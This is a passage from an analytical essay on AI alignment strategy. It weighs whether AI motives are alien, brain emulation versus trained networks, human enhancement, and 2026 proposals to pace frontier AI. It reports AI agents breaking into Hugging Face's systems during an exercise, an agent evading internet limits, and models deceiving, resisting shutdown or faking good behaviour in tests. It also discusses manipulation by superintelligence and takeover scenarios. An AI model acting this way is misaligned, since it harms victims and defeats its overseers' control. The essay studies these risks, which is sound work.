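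A reader replied that Yudkowsky and Soares were already pessimistic before Sydney and had not expected such bad behaviour so soon. An AI that wanted only reward would behave well only while people could control it, so its good behaviour now would be weak evidence of how it would behave later. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* goes further, arguing that the dangerous systems are those that can secretly plan to get what they want, and that the only known examples are people and groups. That is harder to defend now that AI agents can work for hours by themselves. Good behaviour from a system that could have cheated unnoticed is at least some evidence, though it doesn't show what the system would do with much more power.

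Carlsmith also claimed in 2025 that no AI had yet gone badly wrong while pursuing a truly alien goal. Models had deceived people and resisted shutdown in tests, but mostly for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task, protecting a value like harmlessness, or playing a recognisable character. Some may have valued survival or power for its own sake. None had reasoned that it was an alien whose ideal world would be worthless to humans, and that it should therefore plot against them. He said in his talk that we should change our minds if an AI did reason this way.

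The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tests this claim. Nothing in Pachocki's account suggests that OpenAI's agents wanted a world people would find worthless. They seem instead to have given their cybersecurity exercise too much importance, which is close to a motive on Carlsmith's list. The incident therefore doesn't refute him, but it raises a different difficulty for his view. It resembles the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, because the agents followed their rule against manipulating people but did something harmful that the rule didn't cover.

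The incident also shows that Carlsmith's claim can be true without AIs being much like people. We can understand the aim of doing well in an exercise, just as we can understand wanting to make paperclips, but few people would break into another company's systems to do well in one. An AI can have a goal made of ordinary human concepts and still give it more weight than any sane person would.

Despite his criticisms, Carlsmith finds it plausible that today's models have quite alien motives, and he would find it extremely frightening to rely on a superintelligence that did. He thinks strange motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict and could lead it to fake good behaviour in tests. He would like developers to test each AI thoroughly at a fixed level of ability before giving it more power. In the talk, he compares this to getting to know an emulated person before trusting him with an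 important job. It would be reckless to give the emulation a drug on his first day that made him smarter and changed his psychology.

An audience member described a harder case, in which AIs invent a new, more brain-like design and a rival has stolen the current one. The developers have two months to make the new design safe before they put it in charge of their research. Carlsmith agreed that methods that worked on the old design might fail on the new one. His argument works best if progress is gradual. He thinks AIs should help people move to a better-understood kind of AI before anyone builds a superintelligence.

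### Building in sympathy and pride

Developers could try to give an AI better drives instead of relying on rules to hold back strange ones. Byrnes is working on this for brain-like AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines that someone has discovered how the cortex produces intelligence and has used the same methods to build a powerful but ruthless AI. The programmers ask him what the AI should find rewarding. People sometimes turn out compassionate and honest, so he looks for the innate drives that make this possible.

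Byrnes describes two human drives that might be worth copying in an AI. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that he is suffering. Approval Reward works when the friend is thinking about us, and makes us want him to like and admire us. Byrnes thinks it eventually produces pride in being a certain sort of person. He would leave out two related drives, one that makes us enjoy an enemy's suffering and one that makes us want to provoke him.

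Sympathy alone could be disastrous, because an AI that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval Reward should counteract this, since people who take pride in their good character usually respect what others want and follow shared norms. Byrnes thinks an AI needs this sort of pride to be scrupulously honest when a lie would serve its goals. Most people follow norms partly because they want to be good people, and one of Carlsmith's readers similarly worried that without this desire, an AI's rules might only constrain its real aims from the outside. If so, human-like motives would support the refusals that Carlsmith wants.

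Byrnes isn't confident that any of this will work. An AI might not extend its sympathy to humans, just as most of us don't extend ours to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Its desire to achieve things might slowly crowd out its pride in behaving well. The desire for approval may also keep people honest mainly because they could get caught, and a superintelligence might know that it never would be. It could even brainwash us into admiring it. But people sometimes behave well because they care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, and they would gain nothing by brainwashing a cartoon character. Byrnes argues both sides at length and doesn't fully settle the question.

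An AI might also learn its reward too well. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives the example of an AI that values human feedback and decides to kidnap people and force them to praise it. Copying a human drive doesn't guarantee a human result either, because an AI wouldn't grow up in a human body or at human speed. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Human Values Are Contingent* that raising an AI like a child wouldn't be enough, because upbringing affects us partly through the details of our brains. Byrnes expects the situation he imagines to end in human extinction, and describes his work as a search for plans that are "doomed" instead of "super-doomed".

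### Who decides what counts as manipulation?

Even a corrigible AI will have to apply our ideas to cases we have never considered. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that it will need to think much as we do in some of these cases. For example, a society that has always cared about animals in a general way might have to decide whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. There may be no objectively correct way to extend its values to this question, but its members might still want the answer to come from their own way of thinking, even if they couldn't fully describe how they think. Teaching an AI to think this way would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

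Carlsmith doesn't think such precision matters everywhere. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that it must not kill everyone or copy itself out of its developers' control. If it is unsure about a hard moral question, it can often ask. Many edge cases also matter less than clear ones. For example, someone who values life needn't worry much about whether a self-copying pattern on a computer screen is alive. Carlsmith would therefore start with AIs that don't go rogue, even if their motives are somewhat strange, and use their help to make later AIs more like us where the details matter.

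We may not be able to leave the problem of manipulation until later. A superintelligent adviser would know which facts to mention first and which worries to calm, and it could lead us to nearly any conclusion without lying. We need it to distinguish helping us think from steering us, including in conversations too subtle for us to judge afterwards. A superintelligence would probably know where we would draw this line if we understood everything it did, but it would also have to care about respecting that line. A slightly alien idea of manipulation could do serious damage, and we couldn't safely ask the AI to help correct it, because the researchers who asked might be the first people it manipulated.

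## Should safety planning try to bring human-shaped minds first?

A mind copied from a person would already share our idea of manipulation, along with most of our other ideas. That is one reason to try to get such a mind before anyone builds an alien superintelligence. Bostrom calls this kind of plan differential technological development: slowing down the technologies that put humanity at most risk and speeding up those that reduce the risk. He expects people to develop every important capability eventually unless science largely stops. If he is right, nobody can prevent a dangerous technology forever, but governments and funders may be able to influence what arrives before it.

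Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) applied a similar idea to AI research. They wanted safety research to stay ahead of research that makes AI more powerful, so that people would be more likely to keep control if AI began to improve itself rapidly. A plan to put emulation first is more demanding, because it works only if it changes the order of arrival. Suppose trained networks would reach superintelligence in 2035 and a faithful emulation would arrive in 2060. Bringing emulation forward by ten years would not change the order, but the world would still get any side effects of the research. The real gap may be at least this wide, since Saad (2025) thinks detailed emulations of human brains may not be feasible for decades.

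### One dangerous transition or two

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered whether having emulations before AI would make us safer. People know roughly what human minds can do and what they want, so we would understand an emulated person better than an AI. Emulation would probably also start slowly because it needs so much hardware. At the LessWrong memo's estimate of $40,000 an hour, one emulated person would cost about $350 million a year to run, and the first few hundred would hardly transform the economy. By contrast, a company that has just trained a network can run thousands of copies at once.

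An emulation's familiar motives depend on its being a faithful copy of a human brain. If engineers can't work out how some part of the brain learns, they may train a substitute until the whole model performs well. This would make the emulation more capable without making it more human. Its judgement could slowly drift from the original person's, even if it passed every test on its first day.

Bostrom's main worry was that emulation would not remove the need to deal with AI. The emulated people, or whoever employed them, would eventually build one, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions. If AI came first and went well, a friendly superintelligence could help us handle emulation, and there would be only one. The total risk of putting emulation first is:

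total risk = e + (1 − e) × a

Here, e is the chance that the arrival of emulations leads to catastrophe, and a is the chance that AI later leads to one if emulations did not.

The figures below are invented. In them, e is 15%, and help from emulated people makes the later arrival of AI three-eighths less dangerous.

| Risk if AI comes first | Risk from AI after emulation | Total risk if emulation comes first |
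|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 20% |
| 40% | 25% | 36% |
| 80% | 50% | 58% |

Insisting on emulation first would double the total risk for someone who puts the risk from AI at 10%, but reduce it by more than a quarter for someone who puts it at 80%. The plan should therefore appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about how ordinary humans would manage AI. Bostrom reached the same conclusion without numbers. He thought emulation would probably make the later AI transition safer, but that it was very unclear whether the total risk would fall.

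The size of the reduction matters as much as the pessimism. In the middle row, emulation has to cut the danger from AI from 40% to below about 29% to break even. Emulated safety researchers who thought five times as fast as we do might achieve that, but AI developers could employ emulated researchers too. In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon described emulation as "not a stable resting point" but thought it might help people build safe AI. On this view, emulation is useful if people use that period to work out how to build safe AI before somebody builds a dangerous one.

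The research might also produce brain-like AI before it produced an emulation. Suppose such an AI, built in a hurry by people who only partly understood it, carried a 55% risk. In the middle row, the plan would then do more harm than good if brain-like AI had more than a one in five chance of coming first. If that chance were 50%, the total risk would be 46%, compared with 40% without the plan.

Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg, prominent advocates of emulation, are less worried. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, they concluded that emulation research may not help AI research very much, because it need not depend on a better understanding of the brain's algorithms. The memo's low estimate of how much emulation research would speed up AI also supports their view. But a faithful emulation has to be able to learn, and finding out how the brain learns could help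 AI developers. Their argument is therefore stronger for scanning than for research on learning rules. A cautious funder could pay for brain maps but not for research on learning rules, though this would not produce a working emulation.

Byrnes has suggested another reason to fund brain maps. They could show how the steering subsystem produces human social instincts, which anyone trying to build a brain-like AI with drives like ours would need to know.

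### What a copied person could do

A human-shaped mind isn't safe by default. People have always sought power over one another, and many who got it would have seemed reasonable beforehand. They are usually limited because they have one body, get tired, grow old and need other people's cooperation. An emulated person might escape all these limits. Running an emulation at a thousand times human speed would take much better hardware than we have, but the emulated person would then live through a year in less than nine hours.

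Copying also removes a protection that comes from people being different. Suppose a thousand guards each have a 1% chance of joining a coup. If they are separate people who decide independently, about ten will join, and the rest can stop them. If they are copies of one guard in the same state of mind, the average number of traitors is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that nobody will join and a 1% chance that everybody will, leaving no guards to stop the coup.

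In 2010, Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of emulations that behaved almost like a single organism. A copy might accept deletion if it cared about the project and knew that other copies would carry on. Such a group could avoid many of the quarrels that weaken human organisations, which would help it keep promises and also overpower everyone else.

An owner could also edit an emulation. He might alter a worker's brain, test the result, restore the saved version if he disliked it, and try again until the worker never argued. He could then make ten thousand copies. They would all derive from an ordinary person, but might lack whatever made that person refuse a wicked order. The worker would be a victim too, and Benjamin Hilton mentions prolonged suffering among the possible harms in *Whole brain emulation* (2022), a guide for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Hilton favoured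 research on how to govern emulation but was cautious about speeding up the technology.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) found that the danger of brain emulation depends heavily on the order in which its parts mature. They thought emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also thought, with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them, because there would then be more emulations at first.

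The first of these conclusions is now an argument against emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the main obstacle is data rather than hardware, so computers may keep improving for decades while researchers wait for a usable scan. At the memo's prices, running a thousand emulated people would cost $350 billion a year. If hardware were a thousand times cheaper by the time a scan was ready, the same money would run a million. Emulation would then no longer start slowly, which was one of Bostrom's reasons for wanting it.

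Eckersley and Sandberg also thought computer security was very important. If owners can protect their computers, emulation looks comparatively safe, and they thought publishing the software would make it safer still. If computers are easy to take over, a hostile emulation could steal the processing power to copy itself, and publishing the software might be more dangerous. They tentatively favoured open research because they saw some reason to think that computers could be made secure.

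Events in 2026 make this assumption look doubtful. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they used a software flaw that the software's makers did not know about, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. AI that finds flaws can help defenders repair them, so computers might be very secure by the time anyone emulates a human brain, but a policy of openness should probably wait until they are.

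### Waiting for cleverer people

Yudkowsky and Soares, of MIRI, favour a different way of putting human minds first. They want a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, and suggest using the time to make people more intelligent. They expect attempts to build corrigible AI with current methods to fail, so they would rather rely on researchers clever enough to see in advance that a plan won't work.

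Bostrom had made a related argument for enhancement in his 2014 book. He thought more intelligent researchers would speed up work on both building AI and controlling it, but would help more with control. Developers can make AI more capable through trial and error, while someone who has to control a superintelligence may get only one attempt and so will need to foresee the problems.

Producing such researchers by genetic means would require a very long halt. Suppose scientists need ten years to develop a safe way of making hundreds of edits to an embryo, which nobody can do today. The pregnancy takes another year, the children need about 25 years to grow up and train, and they then spend ten years solving the problem. A halt that began in 2027 would have to last 46 years, until 2073. Ordinary embryo selection would take even longer. A treatment for adults would avoid the wait for children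 to grow up, and is the only option that could plausibly fit into a decade or two, but no known treatment makes adults much more intelligent.

A long halt would also become harder to enforce. Suppose a dangerous AI costs $1 billion to train today, and better chips and methods cut that cost by 30% a year. After ten years, it would cost about $28 million, and after 45 years, about $100. A halt lasting decades would therefore have to restrict research into chips and training methods as well as large training runs. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the controls would be severe. Their book suggests making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

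The halt may be worth this sacrifice if they are right that the alternative is extinction, and it might be worthwhile even if enhancement failed, since it would leave time for other solutions. But waiting specifically for cleverer people makes sense only if no other help would come sooner. Carlsmith hopes that corrigible AIs of moderate ability could do much of the same safety research within a few years, and anyone who shares that hope has little reason to wait until 2073. Enhanced people would not automatically be safe either, because they would have human motives and some would presumably want to build what the halt was meant to prevent.

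### Slowing down instead

In 2026, the people building AI began to propose much shorter delays. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the prospect of AI doing AI research. They warned that progress might become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing such research.

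*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support. The headline slightly overstates the request. As Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. Some had doubts even about that. Danny Sawyer of Google, quoted in The Decoder, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one.

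In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for an actual slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. Amodei's second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

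Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He would not have said so in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones.

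Other companies' leaders were mostly supportive, but governments were not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to accept outside evaluators too. Elon Musk backed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance, as Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

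Companies also delayed some of their work. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. The Press Trust of India reported a wider pause in September, after an agent got round limits on its internet access. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027, while smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and said it might wait longer if the improvements were not good enough. OpenAI was reacting to particular failures, but Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay.

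### Fourteen days or ninety

Amodei announced that delay at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also set out principles for a law. The law would let regulators block the training or internal use of a model that was too dangerous. It would also require a company that had trained a much more capable model to wait 60–90 days before using it to improve the next generation, though the company could use it for safety work immediately. This wait, which Amodei calls a speed limit on self-improvement, would give human researchers time to study each model before it helped design another. He still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

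Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He had already compared Amodei's plan to driving more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course is to stop the car. For the sake of argument, he supposes that self-improving AI would pass through six more generations. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Six waits of 60–90 days, as in the legal version, would total 12 to 18 months, which is near the lower end of that range and might roughly achieve his aim. Both totals could overstate the delay, since a company might use the waits for work it had to do anyway.

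Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz makes the more basic complaint that Amodei does not explain why he thinks anyone can, or how he would find out that he was wrong. Mowshowitz also says that the evaluators have not received the full access that the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

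Pachocki had hoped in September that voluntary slowdowns would become common. In November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed a way to decide when they should happen. Developers would agree not to go beyond a certain level of progress in pretraining until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example by finding a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. He would measure progress partly by log-perplexity:

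log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. A recent model scored about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%, and began to produce important new mathematics. Pachocki expects further surprising abilities at 0.68–0.70, or about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

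That level may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to AI doing the work.

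The measure has several weaknesses, some of which Pachocki lists. It doesn't capture the gains from chains of thought, nobody knows the lowest possible score, and companies use different test data. David Manheim adds in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 1,000. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average scores per token will be 1.00 and 0.77. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

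### Who needs AI to be alien?

Several of these proposals would make sense whether or not AI is alien. Chris Olah, who argued alongside Marks and Lindsey that an AI assistant is something like a digital human, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. So did Pachocki, who calls AI an alien mind. Both could sign because the letter is about speed. If AI does most AI research, people will have less time to check each new system, and they need that time as much for an ambitious human-like mind as for a strange one.

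Amodei's reasons do not depend on alien minds either. He describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. Shulman had predicted much the same behavior from copied people, though it sounds inhuman. It also makes no difference to the victims of an attack whether the attackers' motives were strange or merely ruthless.

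Pachocki's case for caution rests partly on AI being alien. He says we can't assume it follows human principles, according to The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’*. If it did follow them reliably, this reason for slowing down would disappear. But he also fears that a few people could use powerful computers to do work that once took thousands of experts, as Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate* reports. That danger would remain, and might be worse, if the AI were perfectly obedient.

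The plan to put emulation first depends much more heavily on AI being alien, because emulation's main benefit is that it produces minds with familiar motives. If trained networks already had motives like ours, emulation would add another dangerous transition for little benefit. MIRI's plan also depends on alien motives, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect catastrophe mainly because they think training produces strange drives. A human-shaped superintelligence could still seize power, but it would be harder to argue that almost any such mind would leave the world worthless, and so harder to justify waiting 46 years.

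### Comparing the measures

The slower schedules would also leave time for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a network. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to use some of the extra time this way. This research is most valuable if AI is alien, because we can't predict an alien mind by imagining ourselves in its place. It would still be useful with a human-shaped AI, which could lie about what it wants, as people can.

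Developers could also try to make trained networks more human-like by keeping their training close to human data. For example, they could do less reinforcement learning, or reward a model only for solutions a person could follow. Linsley and colleagues showed on a small scale that a vision model can become more human-like without losing accuracy. But a developer who accepted only human methods would give up some of what training can discover, as AlphaGo Zero showed, and would probably fall behind rivals who accepted other methods. Developers could therefore adopt this approach more easily if everyone faced the same limits.

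In the table, "human-shaped" means having motives like a person's, whichever route produced them.

| Measure | Does it help if the first superintelligence is alien? | Does it help if it is human-shaped? |
|---|---|---|
| Funding emulation | No. Emulation has come too late, and the research may have slightly hastened AI | Only if the superintelligence is a faithful emulation, and then only with good security and limits on copying and editing |
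| Keeping training close to human data | A little. The AI may have more concepts that we recognise, but the measure has failed to give it our motives | Yes. It makes human-like motives more likely to survive training, though these can include ambition |
| Interpretability research | Yes, and this is where we need it most | Yes, because a human-like mind can still deceive us |
| Limits on scaling | Yes. They give people time to find strange motives before the AI is too powerful to correct | Yes. An AI that works as we do might improve very quickly, and people could misuse it |
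| Enhancing people | Yes, if a halt lasts long enough for them to grow up and do the research | Yes, on the same condition, but there is less reason to wait for them |
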